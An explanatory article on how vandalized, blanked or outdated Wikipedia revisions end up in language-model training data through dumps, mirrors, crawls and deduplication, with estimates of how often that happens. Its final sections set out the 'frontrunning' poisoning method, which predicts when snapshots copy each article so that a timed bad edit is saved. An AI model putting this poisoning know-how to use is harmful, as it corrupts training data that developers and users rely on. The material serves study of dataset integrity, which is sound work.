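# Vandalized, blanked and machine-written wiki pages in AI training data

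## How does a wiki page about a news event end up in a training set?

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers call the first and largest stage of this learning pretraining. Some of the documents come from Wikipedia, the encyclopedia that anyone can edit. Pretraining uses a saved copy of Wikipedia rather than the live site, so it includes whatever each page contained when the copy was made. That timing can matter much more for an article on an election, a shooting or a senator's reported death than for one on a mineral or a medieval bishop. A page about a news event may go through many versions in an hour, some of them false, defaced or nearly empty.

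### What news does to a page

Each time someone saves an edit to a Wikipedia article, the software stores a new revision and keeps the old ones in the page's public history. A revert is an edit that undoes earlier edits and restores a previous version. Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, use reverts to measure bad edits across 17 Wikipedias, and describe a reverted edit as one of poor quality "or otherwise unwelcome". A revert shows that somebody objected to an edit, not necessarily that the edit was wrong.

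Vandalism is an edit meant to damage a page. During the British general election of May 2015, vandals covered the articles on David Cameron, Nick Clegg and other politicians with a red background, a large photograph of the Labour leader and the words "VOTE LABOUR". Blanking means removing all or most of a page's text, as when someone replaced the whole article on Donald Trump in July 2015 with one sentence criticizing him. In an edit war, editors who disagree keep undoing each other's changes, though none of them has to be a vandal. The longest edit war that researchers had found by 2020 was over the biography of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, with 105 reverts by 20 users. Editors can also introduce errors in good faith, for example by correctly copying a casualty figure from a news report that later turns out to be wrong.

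A wiki page about a news event tends to attract many editors and vandals quickly, while the facts are still unsettled. *Approaches for Enriching and Improving Textual Knowledge Bases* (2018), summarizing earlier studies, reports that breaking-news articles attract more editors. It mentions an event that appeared in one language edition six minutes after it happened and in the English one within the hour. Current events, celebrities and controversial subjects are favourite targets of vandals.

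*MJ no more* (2013) describes how the celebrity news site TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death in 2009 before any official confirmation, and how editors around the world then repeatedly changed and reverted the article's tense, the date of death and the circumstances. The edit war caused caching problems that took Wikipedia down. The editors who changed "is" to "was" were right, but changing it back was reasonable at the time. Five months earlier, vandals had edited the articles on the US senators Robert Byrd and Edward Kennedy to say falsely that both had died. In the text of an article, a hoax like that looks much like a true report that hasn't been confirmed yet.

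### Who repairs it

When an editor tries to save a change, Wikipedia's edit filter first checks the new text for patterns typical of vandalism, mostly telltale words. It can warn the editor or stop the edit.

Bots revert much of the vandalism that gets past the filter. The best known on English Wikipedia is ClueBot NG, which two volunteers created in 2010. It scores new edits with a neural network trained on past vandalism, and reverts likely vandalism faster than any person could. Researchers estimated in 2013 that vandalism would stay up twice as long on average without it. Filters and bots are poorly suited to catching a wrong death toll in a well-written sentence, because nothing in the wording shows that the number is wrong.

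People do the remaining checks. Some volunteers patrol the list of recent changes, while others keep watchlists of articles they care about and check them after edits. Occasionally a passing reader spots a problem and fixes it. Most vandalism is removed quickly, but some stays up longer. In September 2025, during a scandal over flood-control money, vandals changed the surname of the Filipino lawmaker Zaldy Co to a pun on "corrupt". The page was restored two hours after someone spotted the tampering. Tran and colleagues add that smaller language editions may lack the volunteers and custom tools that the English one has.

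Administrators, volunteers with extra powers, come in when reverting is not enough. They can block an account, usually after a series of warnings, and they can protect a page, which limits who may edit it. On English Wikipedia the main levels are these:

- Semi-protection admits accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits.
- Extended confirmed protection asks for thirty days and 500 edits.
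- Full protection leaves the page to administrators alone.

Protection can expire on a set date or last indefinitely. An administrator generally imposes it after another editor requests it, so a page about a breaking story has often been damaged by then. Full protection also keeps the article in whatever state it was in, unless an administrator changes the text.

Some Wikipedias go further and review edits before readers see them, using software called Flagged Revisions. As Tran and colleagues describe it, edits by trusted users appear at once, while edits by newcomers and people without accounts wait in a queue until a reviewer approves them. Until then, readers see the last approved version. On German Wikipedia, an account becomes trusted automatically after 300 edits, at least 30 of them with comments. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, stopped new deployments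 in April 2017. By then, twenty-four language editions had switched the system on, including German, Polish, Russian, Arabic, Turkish, Persian and Indonesian.

The system works for readers because its queue hides bad edits from them. Tran and colleagues compared the year before it came on with the year after on 17 of these wikis. The number of bad edits by users without accounts that ever became visible fell by 1.78 standard deviations as soon as the system came on. They found little sign that people made better edits as a result.

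English Wikipedia uses a much smaller version, pending changes, on selected articles. It tried the feature in 2010, dropped it in 2011 and restored it after a discussion in 2012. An edit to an unprotected English article is therefore public as soon as it passes the filter.

Hiding an edit from readers does not necessarily keep it out of a saved copy of the page, because an edit awaiting review is already a revision in the page's history. It may end up in a training set if the copy takes the newest version instead of the one readers see.

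### The routes from page to model

The oldest route is the official snapshot, which Wikimedia calls a dump, a fixed copy of a whole wiki that anyone may download. *Wikimedia data for AI* (Johnson, Kaffee and Redi, 2024) traces these dumps back to at least 2005. It is a review by staff of the Wikimedia Foundation and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models. The Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page now directs users to a newer format, MediaWiki Content File Exports, and marks the older XML dumps as deprecated. Snapshots come out monthly, on a schedule that outsiders can predict.

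A snapshot contains wikitext, the markup that editors type, and somebody has to turn it into ordinary prose. Johnson and colleagues describe the usual steps, which are to discard redirects and other pages that are not articles and then strip out the markup. These steps don't include checking a page's earlier versions. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes an additional step that drops every document of 25 words or fewer. Ai2 meant this to remove template pages and parsing failures, but it would also remove an article that a vandal had blanked. The model would then miss the article, which is arguably better than learning the vandal's sentence. The length filter would not remove a long article with one false line.

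Developers can also get pages from Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's commercial service. It supplies HTML snapshots (the page as readers see it), single articles on request, and a live stream of every change, including changes that editors later hide or fix. Each revision comes with data on whether the page is protected, whether the revision is flagged as stable, and whether it concerns breaking news, along with a score for the risk that someone will revert it. This gives a developer much more information for judging a revision than stripping the markup from a monthly dump would.

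Many developers use neither and take a corpus that someone else has prepared. Johnson and colleagues counted over 100,000 downloads of the Wikipedia dataset on Hugging Face in August 2024 alone. The text in a prepared corpus can be old. Olmo 3, a model family released in November 2025, uses Wikipedia text with a cutoff of March 2023 because Ai2 carried it over from an earlier corpus; Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* page refers anyone who wants that part to the older release. *SwaFlow* (November 2026), a paper on a different kind of language model, trains on the same material. If that copy caught a vandalized sentence in March 2023, researchers were still training on it more than three and a half years later, even if an editor had quickly removed it from the site.

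Wiki text also enters training sets through general web crawls, in which a program fetches pages from across the web. The largest public crawl is Common Crawl. According to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), a study of how attackers could tamper with training data, Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping its live site, which is why datasets that draw on Wikipedia directly use the snapshots. But many other sites republish Wikipedia's articles, and crawlers that visit those sites collect the text along with any errors in it.

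Which version of a page ends up in the training set then depends on how the developer handles duplicates. For *Olmo 3*, Ai2 started from 104 Common Crawl releases through the end of 2024, deleted exact copies, grouped nearly identical documents, and kept the most recently crawled one from each group. A vandalized article usually differs from the sound one by a few words, so the two could easily land in the same group. In that case, the rule keeps the repaired text if the crawler came back after the repair, but keeps the damaged text if the later visit was made while the article was damaged or was to a mirror site that had not refreshed its copy.

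The last route is live lookup, which involves no training. Many AI systems search the web or look up a page while composing an answer, and Wikimedia Enterprise added documentation in 2026 for AI agents that do this with its service. Because the model does not change, the damage lasts about as long as the bad revision stays up. In November 2018, for example, a vandal replaced the main picture in the article on Donald Trump with an image of a penis, and Apple's assistant Siri briefly showed it to people who asked about him.

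### How much of the training data is Wikipedia?

Wikipedia now makes up very little of the text in a training set. BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which many people count as the first modern large language model, took most of its text from English Wikipedia. But in the Dolma 3 pool, from which Ai2 chose the pretraining data for Olmo 3, Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks make up only 6.67 million of 9.97 billion documents, or 0.067%. In the mix that Ai2 finally used, they account for 0.04% of the tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Three quarters of that mix is Common Crawl.

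Wikipedia makes up a much larger share of some other training mixes. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open model, lists Wikipedia at about 0.9% of the pretraining mix and a companion source called "Wikipedia-Extended" at about the same, together some forty times the share in Olmo 3. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), which trains small research models, uses a mix that is 6.0% Wikipedia. That share is high because the whole mix is only 60 billion tokens, while Ai2's ran to trillions. The amount of Wikipedia text available was almost the same, at 3.62 billion tokens compared with 3.69 billion in Ai2's pool. Because the supply of Wikipedia text is limited, its share shrinks as developers add more data from other sources.

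A source can influence a model more than its share of the pool suggests, because developers often give text they trust extra weight or run it through training several times. Johnson and colleagues describe English Wikipedia as "often weighted heavily" even in models much larger than BERT. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports that NVIDIA weighted its data by quality and trained in three phases, with a diverse mix in the first and mainly high-quality datasets, such as Wikipedia, in the other two. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a corpus of openly licensed text, reports that the builders assumed their smaller sources were good and set them to repeat six times over a run of a trillion tokens. When a developer gives Wikipedia extra weight or repeats it, damaged pages get the same treatment as sound ones, because the setting applies to the whole source.

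Repeating Wikipedia in training data is common but far from universal. Olmo 3's main pretraining stage did not repeat it, and used only about two thirds of the available Wikipedia and Wikibooks tokens. All these figures come from developers who publish their training recipes, so closed commercial models may differ.

### What a revert leaves alone

In May 2005 a user added false and defamatory statements to the Wikipedia biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler. They stayed up until they were corrected in September, and remained for another three weeks on Reference.com and Answers.com, which took their text from Wikipedia.

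Those sites did eventually refresh their copies, but a snapshot is a finished file that isn't updated. When an editor reverts a bad edit, the wiki restores the live page and adds a revision to its history, without changing files that people have already saved. If a snapshot includes a malicious edit, the content is in there "forever", according to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, even if an editor reverted it within minutes. The next month's snapshot will probably have the repaired page, but that doesn't fix a corpus already built from the earlier one or a model already trained on that corpus.

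## How often is a damaged version saved by chance?

Suppose for now that nobody is trying to get a bad edit into a snapshot, and that the page is copied at a moment unrelated to when vandals damage it or editors repair it. The chance that the saved version is damaged is then the share of time the page spends damaged.

### The arithmetic

Watch a page for a long stretch of T days. If λ bad edits arrive per day and each stays up for D days on average, there will be λT bad edits in that stretch, adding up to λTD days of damage. Dividing by T gives the chance p that a copy taken at a random moment is damaged:

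p ≈ λ × D

By Little's law from queueing theory, the average number of bad edits on a page at any moment equals the rate at which they arrive (λ) times the average time they stay up (D). This product slightly overstates the chance that a saved copy is damaged, because bad edits sometimes overlap and those minutes count twice. If bad edits arrive independently at a steady rate, the exact chance is 1 − e^(−λD). When the product is 4.2%, the exact chance is 4.1%, so the correction hardly matters unless a page spends much of its time damaged.

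Here are three cases, all invented:

| Invented page | Bad edits | Mean time up | Chance that a copy is damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| News page, open to everyone | 20 a day | 3 minutes | about 4.2% |
| The same news page, protected | 2 a day | 3 minutes | about 0.4% |
| Quiet page | 1 every 200 days | 2 days | 1% |

The open news page is damaged for 60 of the day's 1,440 minutes. In this example, protection keeps out nine tenths of the bad edits and leaves repair times unchanged, so it cuts the chance of saving a damaged version tenfold. The quiet page gets 4,000 times fewer bad edits than the open news page, but its chance is only about four times lower because each bad edit stays up for two days.

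Bad edits to a news page also slow down once the story fades. If the rush of 20 bad edits a day lasts a week, a monthly snapshot has about a 23% chance of falling in that week. A snapshot taken during the rush has a 4.2% chance of catching damage from it, so the overall chance is about 1%, no worse than for the quiet page.

There are also far more quiet pages than busy ones. If a hypothetical wiki had 1,000 busy news pages and a million quiet ones, then at the chances in the table, its snapshot would contain about 42 damaged news pages and 10,000 damaged quiet ones.

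### Why the median misleads

Accounts of how well Wikipedia handles vandalism often quote the median time to revert, which is short. The formula uses the mean, which can be thousands of times longer.

*Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with history flow Visualizations* (Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave, 2004) reports the best-known early figures, from a search of Wikipedia's history up to May 2003 for mass deletions. The search counted any version at least 90% smaller than the page's previous maximum, excluding redirects and edits by administrators. It found 3,574 such versions among 130,596 articles. Half lasted no more than 2.8 minutes, but the mean lifetime was 7.7 days.

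At a mean of 7.7 days each, those deletions add up to about 27,500 days of damage across the wiki. Using the median instead would give a total of seven days. If the number of articles grew steadily from Wikipedia's launch in January 2001, all the articles together had existed for about 56 million days, so roughly one in 2,000 was damaged in this way at a random moment.

Many of the 3,574 deletions looked well-intentioned on inspection, and those may have stayed up longest. Viégas and colleagues therefore separated out 47 unmistakably malicious ones, in which the remaining text contained a particular obscenity. These stayed up for a median of 1.7 minutes and a mean of 1.8 days, so the gap between median and mean also appears in plain vandalism.

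The Signpost (2009), Wikipedia's community newspaper, published a small volunteer study with its raw repair times. The volunteer drew 100 random articles from English Wikipedia on June 11, 2009, and searched each article's history for the most recent clear case of vandalism. Editors had already fixed 23 of the 25 cases found. The median time to repair was four minutes. The mean of the 23 listed times was 5.2 days, but a single edit that lasted 106 days accounts for 89% of the total repair time. Without that edit, the mean would be under 14 hours.

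A snapshot's chance of catching damage depends on the total time that pages spend damaged. Nearly all of that time comes from a few slow repairs, so the median repair time can't be used in place of the mean. The study calls the mean "mathematically and substantively meaningless" because the tail of very long repair times is so heavy. That objection is fair if the question is how long a typical piece of vandalism lasts. It also shows that a mean calculated from 23 cases is very unreliable, since one more long-overlooked edit could double it.

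One way around this is to ignore durations and count how many pages are damaged on a given day. The same study did this in passing and found that 2 of its 100 random articles were still vandalized when the author looked at them, or 2% (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2% to 7%).

Readers of The Signpost raised two good objections to the sampling. One was that drawing articles rather than edits gives an obscure biography the same weight as the article on George W. Bush, which distorts the repair times. Equal weighting is an advantage here, because a snapshot also takes each article once. The other was that checking only the most recent vandalism misses older, subtler falsehoods, so the true share of damaged articles may be higher than 2%. About 8% of the vandalism in the sample was subtle, such as an obscure name carefully misspelled or a location changed to another plausible one.

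### What readers saw

*Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues, 2007), the largest study of damage, measured it by page views. It covered English Wikipedia's edit history from September 2002 to October 2006, about 57.6 million revisions. It classed a revision as damaged if an editor restored an earlier version exactly within 15 revisions, and the edit comment either mentioned vandalism or showed that an anti-vandalism tool had made the revert. To estimate how many people saw each revision, it took each article's traffic from spring 2007 server logs and scaled it back in time.

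They checked their rule for spotting damage against three judges' assessments of 676 revisions that editors had later reverted. Of the revisions the rule flagged, 77% were damaged, and it found 62% of the damaged ones.

The study found about 2.1 million incidents. Damaged revisions made up 5% of all revisions but only 0.37% of the estimated 51 billion views, because most were replaced quickly. Their share of views was 0.67% in October 2006, the last month covered. If the rule's errors were spread evenly across views, correcting for them would raise both view shares by about a quarter, to roughly 0.5% and 0.8%.

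The difference between 5% and 0.37% matters to anyone building a dataset from edit histories, because picking revisions at random would bring in far more damage than picking random moments and taking the version then on display. When revisions are picked at random, a three-minute defacement has the same chance of being chosen as a version that stood for a year. Picking by moment makes each revision's chance proportional to how long it lasted.

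The view figures only approximate the chance that a snapshot saves a damaged version, because popular articles dominate them, while a snapshot contains every article once. This could make the estimate too high or too low, since popular pages probably attract more vandals but also more people who might repair the damage. Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how often people viewed an article and how often they edited it.

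The figures also leave out damage that nobody had repaired by the end of the study, and damage that editors fixed by rewriting the sentence instead of restoring an old version. In an article about a news event, editors would often fix a wrong casualty figure this way, so it would not be counted as damage.

### Has it improved since?

These measurements are all old. In the study of page views, the chance of viewing a damaged page rose exponentially until June 2006, then dropped sharply as repair bots became widely used. Changes in how editors wrote edit comments explained about a third of the earlier rise. On a Wikimedia research mailing list in 2021, researcher Aaron Halfaker wrote that he had wanted to extend the analysis past 2007 but never got the chance. In reply, WSC (2021), a long-standing editor, called the study "a bit of a time capsule" that seemed to predate the edit filters, most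 of the bots and much of the page protection that now limit vandalism.

In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used ClueBot NG's outages in 2011 as a natural experiment and estimated that vandalism would stay up about twice as long without the bot. People and other tools eventually reverted the edits that the bot would have caught, but much more slowly.

If every bad edit stayed up twice as long, every chance in the table above would double. But a bot outage probably affects some pages much more than others. Bots mostly remove obvious vandalism, which makes up most of the damaged time on a busy page through many short incidents. A subtly altered birthplace on a quiet page could last for months whether or not the bot is running.

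Based on the old figures, the chance that an ordinary English article was damaged in a snapshot from the late 2000s was probably between a few in a thousand and a few in a hundred. The chance is probably lower today for crude vandalism, but there is less reason to think it has fallen for small false statements that look like normal edits. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* gives more recent revert times, though its purpose was to work out how long a deliberately timed edit would survive.

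### Pages about breaking news

None of these studies separates out breaking-news pages, and there seems to be no published measurement of how much of the time such pages are damaged. The closest evidence is an extreme case described by Priedhorsky and colleagues, the article "Wiki" in October 2006. It received many bad edits with no apparent pattern, and editors fixed most of them within minutes or hours. Even so, about 330,000 of the article's 3.1 million views that month were of a damaged version. If the views were spread evenly over the month, a copy taken at a random moment had about a one in ten chance of being damaged. That is more than twice the 4.2% chance for the invented news page, so 4.2% is plausible for a page under heavy attack, but this case is little evidence about the average news page.

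In an edit war, editors disagree about which version is the damaged one, and a snapshot contains whichever side's version is up when it is taken. Each side's chance of being saved equals the share of time its version is up, so the side that reverts faster has a better chance, whether or not it is right. When editors were switching Michael Jackson's article between "is" and "was", a snapshot could have contained either tense.

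News pages also contain errors that nobody has noticed yet. If every outlet reports nine deaths and the true number is six, the article may say nine for a day without any bad-faith edits. The formula works for any kind of error, so one wrong figure that stands for a day adds as much expected damage as 480 acts of vandalism lasting three minutes each. For a news page, slow corrections by reporters could easily matter more than vandalism.

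### When text disappears

Blanking harms a training set differently from a false sentence, and the harm depends on how much text is left. If a vandal deletes everything, a length filter like Ai2's will usually drop the page, and the corpus loses the article. Other articles and websites will cover most of the same facts if the subject is famous, but an article on an obscure subject may have been the only full account.

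High traffic doesn't guarantee a quick repair. In the most-viewed incident that Priedhorsky and colleagues found, someone deleted the whole text of the article "Message" in early 2006. The damage lasted 35 hours and got about 120,000 views. The article was Google's top result for "message" at the time, but people edited it only about once every 19 days. A snapshot taken during those 35 hours would have had no usable version of the article.

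In a sample of 308 incidents of damage, the same study found that 14% involved deleting part of an article and 9% involved deleting all or nearly all of it. Software can easily detect that a page has lost all its text, but it has more trouble with a missing section, because good editors remove material all the time. A length filter doesn't help, since plenty of words remain. A 5,000-word article that lost 90% of its text, enough to count as a mass deletion in the 2004 study, would still have 500 words.

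A repair can also leave an article incomplete. In October 2005 someone replaced the introduction to the article on the actor Daniel Baldwin with a false description of him as a college student and frequent liar. The next day another editor removed the false text but didn't restore the introduction. The remaining text looked normal, but the introduction was missing for three months and five more revisions, until someone restored it in February 2006.

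Text missing from a political page may have been removed because somebody disliked it. Before the British election of 2015, an account removed unflattering references to business dealings from the biography of Grant Shapps, the Conservative Party's chairman, and added negative material to the biographies of other politicians. Administrators blocked the account. Shapps and his party strongly denied any connection with it. A copy saved while such an edit stands might contain no false statements and still be one-sided. A model trained on that copy can't learn from the missing text, and a well-written biography doesn't show that a paragraph about a scandal was removed.

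### Systems that copied vandalism

Several well-known services have picked up vandalism from Wikimedia sites and shown it to the public. In 2017 someone vandalized the entry for Bulgaria in Wikidata, a database of facts that all the Wikimedia projects share. As a result, iPhone users who asked for Bulgaria's national anthem got "Despacito", a pop hit of that year, according to an earlier book cited in *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025). Wikidata receives about ten edits a second, too many for volunteers to check each one.

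In 2018, vandalism of the Wikipedia article on the California Republican Party led Google's information panel to list Nazism among the party's main ideologies. That July, Google wrongly showed US senator Orrin Hatch as dead, and people traced the mistake to an edit to his article.

In all these cases a service was looking up its facts or refreshing them regularly, as Siri was when it displayed the vandalized picture of Donald Trump. A service that refreshes every hour will copy many more bad edits than one that takes a monthly snapshot, but it will drop each one about an hour after the repair. At a random moment the two copies are equally likely to be damaged, but each error lasts longer in the monthly copy.

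No one has publicly traced any of these incidents into a model's training data. Trokhymovych and colleagues give the number of the vandalized revision in the Bulgaria case, so anyone with the 2017 Wikidata dumps could look for it. Even if it is there, it would have reached a model only if a developer trained on that particular dump.

Vandalism can also reach a corpus through writers who repeat it. In 2006 *Rolling Stone* printed a story about the actress Halle Berry that relied on false information from a vandalized Wikipedia article. Reverting the wiki page doesn't correct the magazine story, and a crawler could later collect that story as an apparently independent source.

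### The script incident of March 2026

The largest recent incident came from inside the Wikimedia Foundation. Wikimedia sites let users store small programs, called user scripts, that run whenever those users load a page. Volunteers wrote in *The wikis are currently read-only*, an entry on Phabricator, Wikimedia's public tracker for technical problems, that vandals had used a malicious script in 2023 against two Russian-language wikis other than Russian Wikipedia. In 2024 someone saved the script on a Russian Wikipedia user page, where it remained unused for about a year and a half.

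On March 5, 2026, a Foundation employee testing user scripts loaded many of them, including the malicious script, into an account with extensive permissions on Meta-Wiki, the site where Wikimedia projects coordinate their work. The Signpost's *Single-page Edition* (2026) reports that the script spread through pages of code that run automatically for other users, and that accounts with advanced permissions began posting the Russian for "we are closing the project" on page after page. Foundation staff reverted the edits while other compromised accounts were still making them.

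The Foundation published a report on Meta-Wiki titled "March 2026 User Script Incident". VPN Central's *Wikipedia briefly locked editing after malicious JavaScript worm vandalized Meta-Wiki* cites it as saying that the code ran for 23 minutes and caused deletions on Meta-Wiki. Parkinsond reproduces a fuller statement, written in the Foundation's voice, in the security forum discussion *Wikipedia hit by self-propagating JavaScript worm that vandalized pages*. It says that staff had restored the deleted pages and believed there was no permanent damage, and that the wikis were closed to editing for about two hours. The Signpost says they were closed for about one hour. A summary in the same forum discussion counts roughly 4,000 modified pages and 85 users whose script files the code had overwritten. The Foundation also switched off user scripts on all its wikis. Wikimedia Phabricator's *User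 and site scripts are globally disabled* (2026) records that the Foundation turned them back on the same day.

Very little of this is likely to have reached training data. Meta-Wiki mostly holds discussions and project pages, not encyclopedia articles, and volunteers on the tracker wrote that other wikis were unaffected, though people had earlier reported that several were. Two hours is less than 0.3% of a month, so a copy made at a random moment that month would almost certainly have missed the damage.

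Some of the vandalized text may still exist, however. Staff undid the changes by making further edits, which normally leaves the bad revisions in the pages' histories. They did not roll back the database to an earlier state, according to The Signpost. A dataset made from complete histories could therefore include any bad revisions that administrators haven't hidden, though one made from the latest versions would exclude them. A volunteer on the tracker says the Internet Archive appears to have a copy of the page that held the original script.

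### Old versions in crawls and mirrors

Mirror sites keep a bad version until they next update, as happened with the Seigenthaler biography, and an abandoned mirror may keep it for as long as the site stays online. Having more copies also raises the chance that at least one is bad. If 20 mirrors each copied an article at unrelated times, and the article is damaged 1% of the time, there is an 18% chance that at least one copy is damaged.

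If a crawler collected all 20 and the developer kept them all, the undamaged copies would greatly outnumber the damaged one. Developers generally remove near-duplicates, though, because repeated text wastes computation and makes models more likely to memorize it. A common method cuts each document into overlapping runs of a few words and measures how many runs two documents share. If a vandal replaces one 15-word sentence in a 2,000-word article with a false one, the two versions still share about 98% of their five-word runs, so the software treats them as the same document and keeps only one.

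If deduplication keeps one of 20 copies without regard to quality, and one of the 20 is damaged, the damaged copy survives one time in 20. On average, removing duplicates therefore doesn't raise the proportion of damaged text. But when the damaged copy survives, none of the 19 sound copies remains to contradict it.

Ai2's rule of keeping the most recently crawled copy doesn't reliably exclude damaged versions, because the crawler may visit an outdated mirror last. If it fetches a repaired copy in 2023 and in 2024 fetches a mirror last updated in 2019, the rule keeps the 2019 text.

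Versions that differ a lot cause the opposite problem. If an article grows from 1,000 words to 3,000, the old and new versions share at most about a third of their word runs. The software will probably treat them as separate documents and keep both.

Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, found signs of this in trained models. They collected monthly versions of the same heavily edited Wikipedia articles and tested which month's text a model predicted best. That month, which they called the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, often differed from the cutoff date the developer had announced. When they examined open training sets, they found two causes. New releases of Common Crawl contained a good deal of old text, and the developers' methods for removing duplicates didn't reliably remove older versions of the same page.

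*Dated Data* measured how old the text was, not whether anyone had vandalized it. A defacement that lasted three minutes would hardly show up in a comparison between months. But a damaged page on a mirror gets into a corpus the same way an outdated one does, and neither crawling nor removing duplicates involves checking which version is correct.

Articles about news events are especially likely to survive in several versions because they grow and change quickly. The text from the first evening may be a few paragraphs with an early death toll and a suspect whom the police later release. A month later, the article may be ten times as long. Software that compares runs of words treats these versions as two different documents, so both can end up in the training set, often with nothing in either to show which came later.

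## Can someone time an edit so that a snapshot keeps it?

The chances worked out so far assume that nobody times an edit to get into the snapshot. Someone who knows roughly when the software will copy a page can do much better. Suppose a bad edit stays up for three minutes, and the software copies the page once in a 30-day month. If a vandal makes the edit at a random time that month, the chance that the snapshot includes it is 1 in 14,400. If the vandal knows which hour the copy falls in and picks a random moment within it, the chance is about 1 in 20, or 720 times as high.

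*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, by researchers from Google, two other companies and ETH Zurich, gave the name "frontrunning" to making a bad edit just before a snapshot, so that the snapshot saves it before anyone reverts it. The paper's other attack, split-view poisoning, involves buying expired web domains that an image dataset still links to. Frontrunning requires no purchase and only brief control of a page. The researchers assumed an attacker with few resources, little skill and no inside knowledge.

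### Why the copying times were predictable

When the researchers did their analysis, Wikimedia started a snapshot of English Wikipedia on the 1st and the 20th of each month. It also published live progress reports, so anyone could see exactly when a snapshot began. Each snapshot took nearly a day, so knowing the start time alone was not enough to time an edit.

The rest came from the order in which the software processed the articles. It sorted them by the number each wiki page has, cut the list into blocks, and gave each block to a separate worker, a program running in parallel with the others. Each worker went through its block in order, so it reached the first articles many hours before the last.

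The published data showed this order. The researchers plotted edits made around June 1, 2022 by page number and time, and marked which ones the snapshot contained. Within each worker's block, the cut-off between included and excluded edits moved steadily later as page numbers rose, then returned to an earlier time at the start of the next block. The snapshot could therefore include a late edit to one article but miss an earlier edit to another.

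The workers also kept nearly the same pace from one snapshot to the next. If a worker had reached an article ten hours after the start last time, it would probably reach it about ten hours after the start this time:

predicted copy time ≈ this start + (last copy time − last start)

Wikimedia did not publish copy times for individual articles, so the researchers estimated them from which edits had made it into the earlier snapshot. On average, those estimates could have been off by at most 27 minutes. Using them to predict when the next snapshot would copy each article added a second error, usually within about 30 minutes. The predictions tended to be slightly late because each snapshot ran a little faster than the one before. Adding the two errors, the researchers concluded that an attacker could, on average, place an edit within an hour of the copy.

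### How often a timed edit would get in

A timed edit fails if it comes after the software has copied the article, or if an editor reverts it before the software does so. Making the edit earlier reduces the first risk but increases the second.

To measure the second risk, the researchers collected all edits to Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022. They identified reverts by phrases that editors often use in their edit comments, and measured the time between each revert and the edit just before it. On English Wikipedia about half of the reverts came within five minutes, but 32% took more than an hour and about 10% took more than a day.

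They then combined the two risks. Let a be an adjustment that the attacker adds to the predicted copy time of every article (a negative number means editing earlier). For article i, let Rᵢ(a) be the probability that someone reverts the edit before the copy. Let Lᵢ(a) be 1 if the edit comes too late and 0 if it doesn't. Averaged over N articles, the chance of success is:

A(a) = (1/N) × Σ [1 − Rᵢ(a)] × [1 − Lᵢ(a)]

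An edit made before the page is copied adds to the sum its probability of surviving until then, and a later edit adds nothing. The researchers tried many values of a, and the best one gave 6.5%.

That is much lower than 32%, partly because they resolved every doubt about copy times against the attacker. For example, if they knew only that a worker had copied an article between 10:00 and 10:50, they would count an edit at 9:50 as a success only if it was still up at 10:50, even though the worker might have copied the page at 10:01. They would count an edit at 10:05 as a failure, even though the worker might have copied the page at 10:40.

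The paper's formula gives an average chance of 6.5% that a timed edit ends up in the snapshot, though the paper describes this figure as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison. If someone made one timed edit to each of 1,000 articles, about 65 of the edits would end up in the snapshot. The figure does not mean that 6.5% of articles are vulnerable and the rest are safe.

The researchers repeated the analysis on 35 other language editions, and 22 had a higher estimated exposure than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. A smaller wiki takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, which makes its copy times easier to predict. Developers of multilingual models also tend to rely more on Wikipedia. Google trained the multilingual version of BERT entirely on Wikipedia text, in 104 languages.

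The lowest estimates may reflect a shortage of data more than good protection. The researchers used edits to work out when pages were copied, so wikis with few edits had wide intervals for those times, and the researchers' cautious counting pushed those wikis' estimates down. They give Slovak and Slovenian as examples. German, Chinese and Czech are missing because the researchers couldn't get the snapshots for the period.

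### How far to trust the 6.5%

Nobody has tested this figure by making edits. The researchers thought it would be unethical to damage Wikipedia, so they only analysed published data. Their estimate depends on how long other people's reverted edits lasted, and those edits may not resemble a planned attack.

The estimate is probably too low, for several reasons. Searching comments for certain phrases finds many automated reverts, which are fast, but misses fixes by editors who don't use those phrases. The method also treats the last edit before a revert as the bad one, though the damage may have come earlier and lasted longer. Edits that nobody reverted don't appear in the data, and a carefully written false sentence is more likely than an obscenity to go unreverted.

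Many reverted edits are not vandalism. Editors may take longer to undo a clumsy but sincere addition than a page of insults, so counting every reverted edit as vandalism could overstate how long vandalism lasts.

A more recent count by a Wikimedia engineer shows how much the definition of a revert matters. xcollazo (2026), in *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, looked at about 467 million reverted edits across all Wikimedia wikis, treating an edit as reverted if a later revision exactly restores an earlier version of the page. Editors undid only 55% of these edits within 48 hours, and 13% lasted more than a year before being reverted. In the 2023 paper, about 90% of reverts on English Wikipedia came within a day.

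The two figures can't be compared directly, because the newer count covers every year and every kind of wiki. On some small editions of Wiktionary, the dictionary project, more than 99% of reverts came in a later calendar month than the edit they undid. That looks more like bots updating pages than volunteers being slow to notice vandalism. Still, the newer count is a reason not to assume that the 90% figure always holds for Wikipedia.

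The formula also leaves out edit filters, page protection and limits on how fast a user can edit. The researchers acknowledged that rate limits and bans would probably prevent anyone from reaching 6.5% of the encyclopedia. These limits matter much less to someone who wants to change one sentence in one article. That person could also try again after each revert, though repeated attempts make a block more likely. The estimate doesn't count these retries.

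Even a successful attack on all of English Wikipedia would affect very little of a modern training set. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 0.04% of Olmo 3's training data, and poisoning 6.5% of that share would affect 0.0026% of the whole. The researchers argued that their 6.5% estimate was far above what earlier poisoning attacks had needed, but they were comparing a share of Wikipedia with shares of whole datasets.

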